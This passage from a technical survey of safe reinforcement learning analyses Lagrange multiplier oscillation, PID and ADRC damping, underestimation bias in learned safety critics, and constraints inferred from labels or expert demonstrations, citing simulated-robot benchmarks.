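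The theoretical guarantees are weaker for neural networks. Belouadah and colleagues bound the number of steps their method needs to get near a point where the gradients almost vanish and the constraint violation is small. The bound grows as 1/ε⁶ for a tolerance of ε, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 64.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Engineers usually save checkpoints during training and deploy a good one rather than the final policy. If they choose the checkpoint with the highest reward, they will deploy a policy that violates the constraint, even though the average over the cycle looks harmless. In this cycle, that checkpoint is at p = 0.2, with a reward of 1.4 and twice the permitted cost. The problem is general because no policy within the budget can have a higher reward than the constrained optimum, which is 1.2 here, so any checkpoint whose true reward is higher must violate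 the constraint.

Discarding checkpoints whose measured cost exceeds the budget is only as reliable as the measurement. A policy with p = 0.12 exceeds the budget by 20%, yet it has a one-in-three chance of showing a cost of 0.1 or less in 100 test runs. With many checkpoints, some violators will pass by luck, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward among those that pass favours these violators.

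The same danger applies to choosing among training runs. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, tested final policies on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five runs per method. One baseline combined an ordinary multiplier with SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. On a running task called HalfCheetah its average cost was 195.3, with a standard deviation of 389.3. Those figures fit one run with a cost near 975 and four runs near zero. The spread in reward fits the same split, with the reckless run earning about six times as much as the others. Anyone who kept the run with the highest reward would have kept the one that ignored the limit. (This may be more than oscillation, since the multiplier in that baseline follows a learned estimate of cost.)

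### Damping with PID control

Stooke and colleagues' remedy comes from the most common controller in industry, the proportional-integral-derivative or PID controller:

λ = K_P × current overspend + K_I × running total of overspend + K_D × latest rise in cost

with floors at zero. The ordinary multiplier has only the middle term. The first term responds to a violation at once and vanishes when the violation ends. The third responds while cost is still rising, even before it reaches the budget.

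In the two-action example, the first term works like friction. Writing x for p − 0.1 and setting K_I = 1 and K_D = 0, the two equations combine into:

x″ + K_P x′ + x = 0

This is the equation of a damped spring. With K_P = 0.25, the swings shrink by more than half each cycle, and with K_P = 1, less than 3% of the swing remains after one cycle. In some problems, the curvature of reward and cost also damps the swings. That doesn't happen in the example because both are linear in p.

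The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons among hazards. Adding a proportional term largely eliminated the four-legged robot's cost oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Across four tasks, with four runs per setting, the term reduced the total cost above the limit during training for every multiplier learning rate below 0.1. At higher rates, the running total changed fast enough to dominate. Adding the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

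PID control still depends on the scale of reward, as a relaxation cost does. If all rewards grow tenfold, the right multiplier also grows tenfold, and the controller behaves as if its settings were ten times smaller. Stooke and colleagues counter this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning then looked almost the same over a hundredfold range of reward scales.

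Later comparisons are less favorable to PID control. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests on nine tasks, it had more violations than the ordinary multiplier on seven, and it also recovered from them faster on seven. The higher counts may be partly because a count treats small and large excesses the same. A policy held exactly at its budget will still measure above it about half the time because of noise. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, citing a 2025 comparison by Spoor and colleagues, reports that PID control often fails to beat the ordinary update.

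### Newer ways to shorten the delay

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) treats all unexplained movement in cost as one disturbance, estimates it from recent costs and cancels it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ADRC to set the multiplier. The formula contains the three terms of PID control, and no others when the target is constant. The method adds an automatic choice of one of the settings and a target that moves smoothly from the policy's current cost down to the budget.

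The moving target seems to matter most. In one test on a simulated racing car, the policy exceeded the limit in 84% of training with an ordinary multiplier, 79% with PID and 33% with the full method. Without the moving target, the full method's figure rose to 65%. So temporarily loosening the budget reduced violations, presumably because the multiplier no longer built up a huge penalty at the start and then overshot. The budget returns to the original limit on a schedule that reward does not affect.

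Belouadah and colleagues add a proportional term that acts only above the budget. They scale it by how sharply cost responds to changes in the policy, because where the response is steep, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. Policies trained this way returned to the budget sooner than with an ordinary multiplier on all nine tasks. On Ant, a four-legged running task, they took 5.2 epochs of 20,000 steps instead of 14.0. The number of violations fell on seven tasks, stayed the same on Ant and rose on one.

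Structural dual adaptation, the method of Yu and colleagues, drops the running total. It calculates λ afresh from each batch of runs, using the average cost plus a second average that gives more weight to runs with high penalised reward. If all runs cost the same, the penalty starts once cost passes half the budget. This early start explains only some of the improvement. On Ant, a version that also started at half the budget but used a fixed reference point violated the limit in 24.8% of updates, compared with 6.7% for the full method. The full method also changed λ by more than ten times as much per update as the ordinary multiplier did, with far fewer violations. The problem with the ordinary multiplier is therefore that it reacts too late, since a penalty can change a lot and still keep the policy within its budget.

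Without a running total, though, nothing forces average cost back to the budget. If all runs have the same cost, Yu and colleagues' formula implies that, with a budget of 25 and their default settings, cost settles at 12.5 + 5λ, where λ is the multiplier. Any task that needs a multiplier above 2.5 would then settle over budget. They derive a theoretical bound on this excess, and their final policies stayed within the mean budget in all 18 settings of HASARD, a benchmark of tasks in which the policy sees first-person images.

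SGPC keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a second one that can only rise. During training it samples small changes to the policy's action, and if a learned critic predicts a lower violation for one of them, it pulls the policy towards that change. The pull gets stronger each time and never weakens, so a policy that goes back over the limit faces the full penalty at once. The trainable budget, by contrast, could only loosen. SGPC also tends to be more cautious than the limit requires. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, none of the 16 average costs exceeded 15.6, against a limit of 25.

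The table compares each method with an ordinary multiplier in two cases, one where the method did well and one where it did less well. PPO, TD3, SAC and DDPG are the underlying learning algorithms. The measures differ, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Task and algorithm | Measure | Ordinary multiplier | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRC | CarPush, TD3 | Share of training over the limit | 80.9% | 40.6% |
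| ADRC | RacecarGoal, DDPG | Share of training over the limit | 71.4% | 68.4% |
| CSPO | Hopper, PPO | Violations after the first 30% of training | 83.2 | 13.3 |
| CSPO | PointButton, PPO | Violations after the first 30% of training | 82.6 | 104.0 |
| Structural dual adaptation | Ant, PPO | Share of training over the limit | 38.7% | 6.7% |
| Structural dual adaptation | Walker2d, PPO | Share of training over the limit | 41.7% | 13.0% |
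| SGPC | HalfCheetah, SAC | Final cost, limit 25 | 195.3 | 0.0 |
| SGPC | HalfCheetah, TD3 | Final cost, limit 25 | 9.9 | 15.6 |

All of this evidence comes from simulated robots and games, and each group tested its own method.

### Multiplier networks

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* describes two further problems that arise when a multiplier network gives each state its own penalty. First, because the network generalises, an overshoot in one state spreads to similar states. Second, when the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the hazard disappears from the recent data, so later updates can erode a penalty that worked and is still needed.

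The paper's remedy, ALaM, adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which damps oscillation much as a proportional term does. It also trains the multiplier network by regression towards the theoretically correct multiplier for each state. Over eight tasks with five runs each, ALaM's learning curves were visibly steadier than an ordinary multiplier network's. A variant with the squared penalty but without the regression oscillated more.

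The experiments give little direct evidence that the ordinary network forgets learned penalties. Maps of the learned multipliers show that, at high speed, it instead assigned a high penalty almost everywhere, including safe places. Its policies were also too cautious on the button-pressing tasks. Forgetting may still happen in longer training, but in these tests, generalising large penalties did more harm.

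### Whether oscillation erodes the constraint

An oscillating multiplier makes the penalty too weak for part of each cycle and too strong for the rest, but it doesn't change the budget or the cost function. This would count as erosion only if cost stayed above the budget on average, or if each cycle centred on a higher cost than the last. The formula for average overspend rules out both over the long run, provided that λ stays bounded and follows the true cost, so oscillation alone cannot cause a lasting excess.

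A policy can stay over budget if it keeps getting better at turning risk into reward. Suppose the extra reward from the risky action rises steadily by 0.01 per unit of time. λ must rise at the same rate to keep up, but it rises only while the policy is over budget. The policy therefore centres on p = 0.11, 10% over budget, for as long as the improvement continues. A proportional term does not remove this lag, but a faster running total reduces it. If the policy instead found safer ways to earn reward, the required λ would fall and the lag would leave the policy under budget.

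The HASARD results look like such a lag. With an ordinary multiplier, average cost late in training was above the budget in 15 of the 18 settings reported by Yu and colleagues. If each setting were equally likely to end above or below the budget, 15 or more would end above it less than once in 200 times. This assumes the settings are independent, which they are not, since they are six tasks at three levels of difficulty. In 14 of the 15, the excess was between 4% and 14%. With PID control, 9 of 18 settings ended above the budget, none by more than 5%. Checking whether rising rewards caused the excess would require the multipliers from those runs. If the multipliers were still climbing at the end, the lag explains the excess.

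Other benchmarks show no such tilt. In Belouadah and colleagues' nine tasks, the ordinary multiplier ended above the limit of 25 on four and below it on five, with an average of 25.1. Liu and colleagues' two baselines with ordinary multipliers ended above the limit in 7 of 16 cases. In the ADRC experiments, the ordinary multiplier violated the limit in 55% to 87% of training, but those figures include the start, before the penalty has built up.

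Implementation choices can also push the average cost above the budget. Many programs cap λ to keep training stable, and if meeting the budget requires a λ above the cap, the policy exceeds the budget indefinitely. Others update λ with an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. In the extreme case where all steps have the same size, the cost spends equal time above and below the budget over a full cycle of λ, regardless of how far it deviates. Cost can exceed the budget many times over but can fall below it by at most the whole budget, so the average can easily be too high.

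The symmetry also requires a budget above zero. If the budget is zero, every deviation from it is a violation, so λ can never fall. In the example, λ rises until the risky action stops and then stays constant. With a real policy that still errs occasionally, λ would keep rising indefinitely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, observe that with limits near zero, policies often either stop improving or still exceed the limit. They use a fixed penalty instead, partly because the ideal multiplier for very dangerous states may be infinite.

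A policy can meet its budget exactly on average while spending unequal amounts of time above and below it. The equations above let p change at the same speed whether it is large or small, but in many policies the probability of a rare action changes more slowly, roughly in proportion to its size. With dp/dt = p(2 − λ) and a start at p = 0.3, the policy swings between 0.3 and about 0.02. It spends only 36% of the time over the budget of 0.1, but it rises much further above the budget than it falls below it, so the average is still 0.1. Yu and colleagues measured similar violation rates of 38.7% and 41.7% for the ordinary multiplier, so a rate below one half does not show that a policy leans towards caution.

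The two halves of a cycle may also differ in the harm they do. Suppose damage grows with the square of p, as it might if simultaneous accidents overwhelm the people responding to them. A steady policy at p = 0.1 causes damage of 0.01. The original cycle between 0 and 0.2 has the same average cost and reward, but its average damage is 0.015, which is 50% higher. If training takes place in the real world, people suffer that extra damage during training, and a later cautious phase does not undo their injuries.

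## Simulated control: policies trained against learned safety critics

A multiplier keeps average cost within the budget only if its updates use the true cost. Many methods instead update both the multiplier and the policy using a safety critic, a network that predicts an action's future cost, so an error in the critic can distort both updates.

### How a safety critic learns

The critic Q_C(s, a) estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. Later costs count for less. A cost t steps away has the weight γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Training repeats four steps:

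1. The policy acts, and a buffer stores the state s, the action a, the cost c and the next state s′.
2. For each step in a batch from the buffer, the current policy picks an action a′ in state s′.
3. The software computes a target, y = c + γQ_C(s′, a′), which is the observed cost plus the critic's own prediction of what follows.
4. It changes the critic's weights to reduce (Q_C(s, a) − y)².

The third step is called bootstrapping because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. This lets it learn from single steps, but its predictions of danger spread slowly to earlier steps. Suppose a robot hits a wall on its third move, at a cost of 1, γ is 0.9, and a new critic predicts 0 everywhere. If each round of training moves every prediction fully to its target, the first round raises only the prediction for the third move, to 1. The second round raises the prediction for the second move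 to 0.9, and the third raises the prediction for the first move to 0.81. Until then, the critic predicts no cost for the first move, so a new critic tends to underestimate cost even before any policy has exploited its errors.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) trains its critics this way on stored past experience. Reward affects such a critic only through the policy, which determines the data in the first step and the next action in the second.

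### How the policy uses the predictions

In primal-dual training, the policy shifts towards actions with a high value of Q_R − λQ_C, where Q_R is the predicted future reward. Methods that learn from stored experience often use Q_C to update the multiplier λ too, including the SAC baseline that far exceeded its limit on HalfCheetah. Wu and colleagues point out that errors matter more in cost predictions than in reward predictions, because reward predictions can be far off and still rank the actions correctly, while a cost prediction on the wrong side of a fixed limit moves λ in the wrong direction.

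A critic can also filter actions before the policy carries them out. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes the common form, in which the software compares each action's score with a threshold and substitutes another action if the first looks unsafe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) combines a multiplier with a filter that draws 100 actions from the policy and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

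### The selection of understated costs

Choosing the lowest of several noisy cost estimates tends to select an understated one, and the error grows with the number of actions. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.35. If the limit is 0.4, at least one action appears to satisfy it 82% of the time, although none does. With two actions the lowest estimate averages 0.44, and with 100 it averages 0.25. (A filter that draws 100 actions from one policy faces a milder version, because similar actions tend to have similar errors.)

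Most policies also care about reward, which weakens the effect. Suppose the rewards of the ten actions vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the critic's errors, and the policy picks the action with the highest reward minus λ times estimated cost. At λ = 0, the chosen action's estimated cost averages 0.5, the correct value. The average falls to 0.43 at λ = 1 and 0.35 at λ = 10, so with a heavier penalty the policy selects more strongly for underestimated costs. The effect shrinks when true costs differ by much more than the critic's errors, because the action with the lowest estimate is then usually safer.

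*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* gives a version of this argument for gradual policy updates. It compares two policies, each one small update away from the same starting policy, where one update uses the true costs and the other uses the critic's estimates. If the critic's estimates are not too high, on average, for the policy updated with the true costs, they are too low for the policy updated with the estimates.

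Bootstrapping then enlarges the error, because an understated cost becomes part of the target for earlier steps. If selection makes every target too low by 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall grows to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 and then levels off. The bias should therefore be large but bounded.

### Measured bias

Wu and colleagues compared the critic's predicted cost with the true cost for SAC-Lag, which combines the SAC algorithm with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. They estimated the true cost at intervals by running the current policy for 100 episodes. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded its cost limit.

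*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* made the same comparison for CPO (from *Constrained Policy Optimization*) and a PID-controlled multiplier, using 1,000 episodes per measurement. Both methods consistently underestimated cost across several environments. The paper plots the bias but doesn't give a single number for its size.

The paper's method, MICE, stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. This extra cost gets a larger weight when the critic's prediction is below the discounted cost observed in sampled runs, and a smaller weight when it is above. The main tests covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, using a cost limit of 25 and six runs per method. The baselines were the PID-controlled multiplier, a projection method called CUP, and two methods designed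 for zero violations, Saute and Simmer. MICE's measured bias approached zero, and it had far fewer violations than the baselines overall while earning about as much reward or more. On the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

The effect of the extra cost depends on where it applies. Replacing it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This supports the claim that understated cost causes violations, though MICE also steers the policy away from remembered dangers, which could reduce violations even with an unbiased critic.

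The curves also don't show whether the cause is selection or slow learning. The paper notes that a critic with random starting values is likely to be too low in high-cost regions, as in the example of the robot and the wall. More training might fix slow learning, but it also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the critic's errors. Wu and colleagues tested this on two tasks by increasing the number of updates per step of experience from 1 to as many as 20. Their baselines earned more reward but obeyed the constraint no better, which fits selection more easily than slow learning.

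### Combining several critics

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy favours actions whose reward the critic overestimates. To counter this, the popular algorithm TD3 trains two reward critics and uses the lower prediction. Using the lower prediction for cost adds to the error, because the policy already favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The table extends the ten-action example to several critics with independent errors. The true cost is 0.5 in every case.

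| Rule for combining critics | Average estimate for one given action | Average of the lowest of ten estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Lower of two | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Higher of two | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Average of four, plus half their standard deviation | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Highest of four | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) train an agent that learns a simulator of the game it plays. Before each move, the agent simulates 512 continuations of 15 steps and adds a prediction of the cost of what comes after. Two critics predict this cost, and the agent uses the lower prediction to avoid overestimating costs and being needlessly cautious. If fewer than 99% of the continuations look safe, a backup policy trained to minimise cost makes the move.

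The shield still reduced violations during training. In the shooting game Assault, they fell from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, a submarine game, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. Each figure comes from a single run. The comparison is between a shield and no shield, so it is unclear how many more violations the higher prediction would have prevented. The selection effect is also weaker here than in primal-dual training, because the main policy is trained only on reward and not toward actions with low predicted costs. Even without selection, though, the lower of two predictions is too low on average, as the table's first column of figures shows.

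*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* tested using the higher of two cost critics' estimates on two navigation tasks. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, which the paper attributes to correlation between the two slowly changing networks. The table suggests that some bias would remain even if their errors were independent, since 0.43 is still below 0.5.

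*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) filters actions using the highest prediction from an ensemble of critics, so that an action is not treated as safe because of one low estimate. Wu and colleagues use the rule in the table's fourth row, with four critics for running tasks and six for navigation tasks. The critics share their training data and differ only in their starting weights. They tend to agree where data is plentiful, so the added caution fades as the policy settles.

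Critics can agree and still be wrong, however. On PointButton2, where a robot must press buttons among moving obstacles, Wu and colleagues' cautious estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. They attribute this to the rarity of costs in that task. If every critic in an ensemble has been trained on data with almost no costs, all of them will predict low values, and the level of disagreement between them will not reveal the error.

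Disagreement among critics can also make a filter less cautious, depending on how the filter uses it. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train an ensemble of critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for the next half second. They give priority to the most pessimistic predictions, which makes the filter step in sooner. But they let the filter relax its requirement in proportion to the critics' disagreement, so for the same predicted shortfall in safety, it corrects the action less when the critics disagree more. The robot still failed less often than robots trained without the filter or with a standard one.

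### Raising the estimate where data is missing

Bharadhwaj and colleagues build caution into the critic's training. Their critic predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, and the environment reports only whether a failure has occurred. They add a term to the loss:

−α × (average prediction for the current policy's actions − average prediction for the stored actions)

Reducing the loss raises the predicted risk of actions the policy now favours and lowers it for actions in the buffer. These changes cancel if the two sets of actions are the same, but if the policy has moved to actions with little data, their predicted risk rises. The term therefore opposes the selection effect where it is most likely to occur, and the weight α controls the strength of this opposition.

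Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: steering a point and a car around traps, pushing a block without topling it, pushing a block without leaving a set area, and walking on four legs without falling. The baselines included CPO, a fixed penalty for failures and a critic ensemble. The new method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and its reward was comparable or better. CPO and the ensemble also reached almost zero failures eventually, so the main advantage was early in training. A critic that learns only from failures can't be trained until some occur, and failures still occurred with a limit of zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them to errors in the untrained critic.

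### Forgetting danger

Like a multiplier network, a critic may lose what it learned about a danger once the policy has learned to avoid it. Suppose a buffer holds the latest million steps, and the share of dangerous ones falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A batch of 256 steps would contain two or three dangerous steps at first, but later only about one batch in 39 would contain any. Nearly all updates then train the critic to predict low costs, and because each weight affects predictions for many states, those updates can also lower the predicted cost of the rare danger.

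In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues demonstrated the cycle in networks that predict reward. In one experiment, a player on a slope earns more reward the higher she stands, but falls off if she goes past the top. The network quickly learned a good policy, but with further training the policy collapsed into always moving uphill, and the player fell again. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, failures settled at a constant rate.

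A separate "fear model" predicts whether a catastrophe will happen within a set number of steps. Half of each training batch comes from a separate buffer of dangerous states. The main network subtracts the predicted danger, multiplied by a fixed factor, from its reward target. On the slope, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Seaquest, the fear model increased the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

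Lipton and colleagues also tried training the ordinary network more often on stored catastrophes, but this did not help. They concluded that the agent needs advance warning of a catastrophe. Replaying old failures may therefore not be enough by itself. The experiments do not show how quickly a safety critic would forget, because the forgetting occurred in the reward network and the fear model always had its danger buffer.

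Newer designs differ in how long they keep data from earlier unsafe steps. Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe steps separately and draw a fixed share of each batch from each store. They argue that the critic would otherwise overfit to the current stage of training and forget earlier ways of failing. Their main experiments vary the terrain, the disturbances and how far ahead the critic predicts, so they do not isolate the benefit of the separate stores.

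*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), in its version for algorithms that learn only from fresh data, discards samples from older policies. MICE likewise fills its memory with unsafe states that the previous policy visited. Relying on recent data keeps the predictions relevant to what the current policy is likely to do, but after a long safe stretch the memory may hold few examples of the dangers that the policy has learned to avoid.

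A critic's training data may also lack the relevant actions from the start. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained on data from a purely cautious robot policy, which may never grasp the bag it is supposed to move. At deployment, the critic evaluates a different policy that drags the bag along the table. The training data contains few, if any, such actions, so it gives little reason to trust the critic's predictions about them.

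### Correction by new failures

Underestimates of cost tend to be corrected because the policy acts on them. When it takes an action that is worse than predicted, the actual cost enters the buffer, and training on the squared-error loss raises the estimate. Suppose each trial moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the true cost. With a limit of 0.4, the filter then allows an action with an estimated cost of 0.35 and a true cost of 0.5 four times before blocking it.

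If the critic instead rates a safe action as dangerous, the policy avoids it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a fixed environment, a critic that retains everything it has learned could therefore make the constraint too strict rather than loosen it.

Some of the evidence fits this reply. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' experiments, average failures fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes. Wu and colleagues found that the disagreement among their critics shrank towards zero during training and that their cautious estimate approached the true cost. They attribute part of this to an additional penalty on the squared violation, which reduces oscillation in the policy and so concentrates the data near the policy's final behaviour.

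But correcting the critic requires the policy to cause real harm. Four trials matter little in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a road. The argument also depends on the policy running out of actions whose danger the critic underestimates. A policy with continuous actions has infinitely many to choose from, and each change in its behaviour can lead it into states where the critic has no data. If the critic also forgets what it has learned, the same harm may have to occur repeatedly to correct it.

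### The price of caution

A critic that overestimates cost also blocks safe actions. In the example, using the highest of four predictions removes the bias in the lowest of ten estimates, but it overestimates the cost of any given action by an average of 0.1. An action with a true cost of 0.35 then gets an average estimate of 0.45, so a limit of 0.4 usually rules it out.

Wu and colleagues varied the multiple of the standard deviation that they add to the average prediction. Higher values generally led to lower cost, but values that were too high limited reward. Without this addition, the policy committed many more violations, and on two of the navigation tasks it never learned to satisfy the constraint. In tests by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a stricter limit led to fewer failures but slower gains in reward.

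Too much caution may make a system less safe. When Ju and colleagues extended the critic's predictions from 25 steps to 50, the critic became harder to train and tended to overestimate risk on unfamiliar terrain. The filter intervened more often, reward fell, and in some conditions the robot completed fewer runs without failing. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* identifies a related problem in an earlier filter, which blocks some actions even in states where no action could lead directly to a violation. The paper's method avoids this by first checking whether the state itself is safe.

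A cautious method can still earn more reward than other methods. Wu and colleagues also tested their method on a live advertising platform, where a policy set bids for 47,244 advertisers, subject to each advertiser's target return, and could change only once a week. In the fourth week, their method's violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four baselines, and it brought in more than twice the payments of the best baseline. The method combines the cautious critics with the squared penalty, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

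### Standing or growing bias

These studies establish a persistent bias. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* and Wu and colleagues both track the gap between predicted and true cost during training, and describe the predictions as too low. Neither claims that the gap keeps widening as the policy improves. The forgetting that Lipton and colleagues observed on Cart-Pole likewise led to a constant rate of failures.

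A wider gap between predicted and true cost late in training would be hard to interpret, because the true cost changes with the policy and the gap could widen just because there is more cost to predict. A clearer test would be to save the critic at intervals and measure its error on both the current policy's actions and a fixed set of dangerous actions from early in training. If the error grew only on the current policy's actions, that would suggest the policy was selecting actions whose cost the critic underestimates. If the critic also came to underestimate the cost of the early actions, that would suggest it was forgetting them.

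## Simulated control: constraints learned from labels and demonstrations

A safety critic learns from a true measure of how unsafe each step is. When nobody can write that measure down, training has to infer the constraint itself, usually from people's labels or an expert's behaviour. People label the policy's runs, or the training method compares them with the expert's. Reward determines which situations those runs reach, and therefore which mistakes in the learned constraint are exposed.

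### A logical rule with unknown numbers

To fill in the unknown numbers in a logical rule, Yifru and Baheri repeat four steps:

1. A search finds the numbers that best separate the runs labelled safe from the runs labelled unsafe.
2. Primal-dual training finds a policy for the resulting rule. Each step that breaks the rule costs 1, and the budget is zero.
3. An expert labels 50 runs of the new policy.
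4. The new labels join the old ones. Training ends if enough of the 50 runs were safe, and otherwise goes back to the search.

The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the numbers and uses it to choose which numbers to try next. The score to minimise is the balanced misclassification rate:

½ × (share of safe runs the rule rejects + share of unsafe runs the rule accepts)

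The balance matters because the policy's runs become safer during training. If 95 of 100 labelled runs are safe, a rule that permits everything misclassifies only 5% of the runs. Its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as for a rule that forbids everything.

The method was tested on three simulated tasks, starting each time with 10 safe and 10 unsafe runs. In Circle, a robot earns reward for circling fast near the rim of an area, and the two unknowns are the positions of the boundaries on either side. In Goal, a robot visits a series of targets among eight round hazards. The hazards' radius is known but their centres are not, which leaves 16 unknown coordinates. HalfCheetah, the running task, has one unknown, a speed limit. Training took an average of 9 rounds in Circle, 17 in Goal and 6 in HalfCheetah, so the expert had to label between 300 and 850 new runs per task.

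In Circle, the learned left boundary was −0.93 instead of −1.20, which is 0.27 too strict, and the learned right boundary was 1.064 instead of 1.00, which is 0.064 too loose. The learned speed limit was 3.35 instead of 3.21, about 4% too high. In Goal, the learned hazard centres were 0.25 from the true ones on average. The worst was off by 0.60, one and a half times the hazard's radius, which left about four fifths of that hazard outside the learned rule.

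The table gives the average reward and cost per run at the end of training, over three random seeds.

| Task | No constraint: reward, cost | True rule: reward, cost | Learned rule: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 111.3, 390.3 | 54.9, 1.41 | 57.0, 8.39 |
| Goal | 28.2, 48.8 | 11.5, 4.9 | 16.5, 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,371, 957.6 | 2,676, 1.67 | 2,115, 0.62 |

Yifru and Baheri write that their method closely mirrors training with the true rule. That is fair for HalfCheetah and roughly fair for Circle. In Goal, however, the policy had five times the cost of the true-rule baseline and 43% more reward, as one would expect if the learned rule missed some unsafe behaviour. The stopping condition allows this, because training on Goal ended once more than 75% of the labelled runs were safe, compared with 90% for the other two tasks.

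The learned speed limit was too high, but it correctly classified every labelled run used to check it. None of those runs can have had a top speed between 3.21 and 3.35, so the labels gave no reason to lower the limit.

As with safety critics, errors that make the constraint too strict should last longer than errors that make it too loose, because the policy never produces the runs that would correct the overly strict ones. The larger error in Circle was on the strict side, which is consistent with this expectation, but two boundaries are too few to establish a pattern.

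No person labelled anything in these experiments. A program applied the true rule to every run, so the labels contained no mistakes.

### Learning the constraint from an expert

When an expert's demonstrations replace the labels, the constraint is learned by comparing the expert's behaviour with the policy's. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) train a network to score how acceptable each action is. Each update raises the scores of the expert's actions and lowers the scores of the policy's actions, so the two effects cancel where the expert and the policy behave alike.

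The method requires a known reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that many combinations of reward and constraint would otherwise account for the same demonstrations. Even with a known reward, a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do would fit the demonstrations, so researchers look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the expert's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues do this with an extra term that pushes every score towards "permitted". The term makes the constraint more lenient, but the designer fixes its strength and reward does not affect it.

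*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* describes the process as a game. The policy maximises reward under the current constraint. The constraint is then chosen to maximise

J_C(π) − J_C(expert)

which is how much more it charges the policy than the expert. The policy's budget is whatever the expert would be charged under the same constraint.

In the two-action example, suppose the expert takes the risky action 10% of the time, the policy takes it with probability p, and the constraint assigns it a cost c. The policy's expected cost minus the expert's is c(p − 0.1). The derivative with respect to c is p − 0.1, so c rises whenever the policy takes the risky action more often than the expert. (For a cost function trained on the policy's own objective, the corresponding gradient was −λp, which is never positive.) The constraint therefore can't stay at c = 0, where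 the policy takes the risky action every time and the derivative is 0.9.

The paper proves that at least one of the constraints the method produces leads to a policy with at least the expert's reward and a true cost only slightly above the expert's. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates. The theoretical version of the method scores each new constraint against all earlier policies, not just the latest, so a danger that the policy has learned to avoid still affects the score. This should guard against the forgetting seen in safety critics.

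This guarantee is relative to the expert. If the expert speeds, the learned constraint permits speeding.

### Repeated fitting compared with fitting once

The paper's experiments directly compare learning the constraint alongside the policy with learning it once beforehand. A simulated four-legged robot had to either stay out of a forbidden area or keep to a speed limit. The baseline, adapted from earlier work by Chou and colleagues, fitted the constraint once to high-reward runs collected in advance. The table shows averages over three seeds.

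| Constraint and method | Error in learned constraint | Reward relative to expert | True cost relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Area, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Area, fitted once | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, fitted once | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

After ten rounds, joint training was more accurate and safer in both tasks than fitting the constraint once, probably because each new policy exposes unsafe behavior that the last constraint failed to forbid, which data collected in advance cannot do.

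In the area task, the policy's true cost rose between the first round and the tenth. The constraint had started out too strict and had to loosen to become correct. By the tenth round it was closer to the true constraint, and the policy was still safer than the expert, so the rise in cost was not erosion.

### When the learned constraint forbids too much

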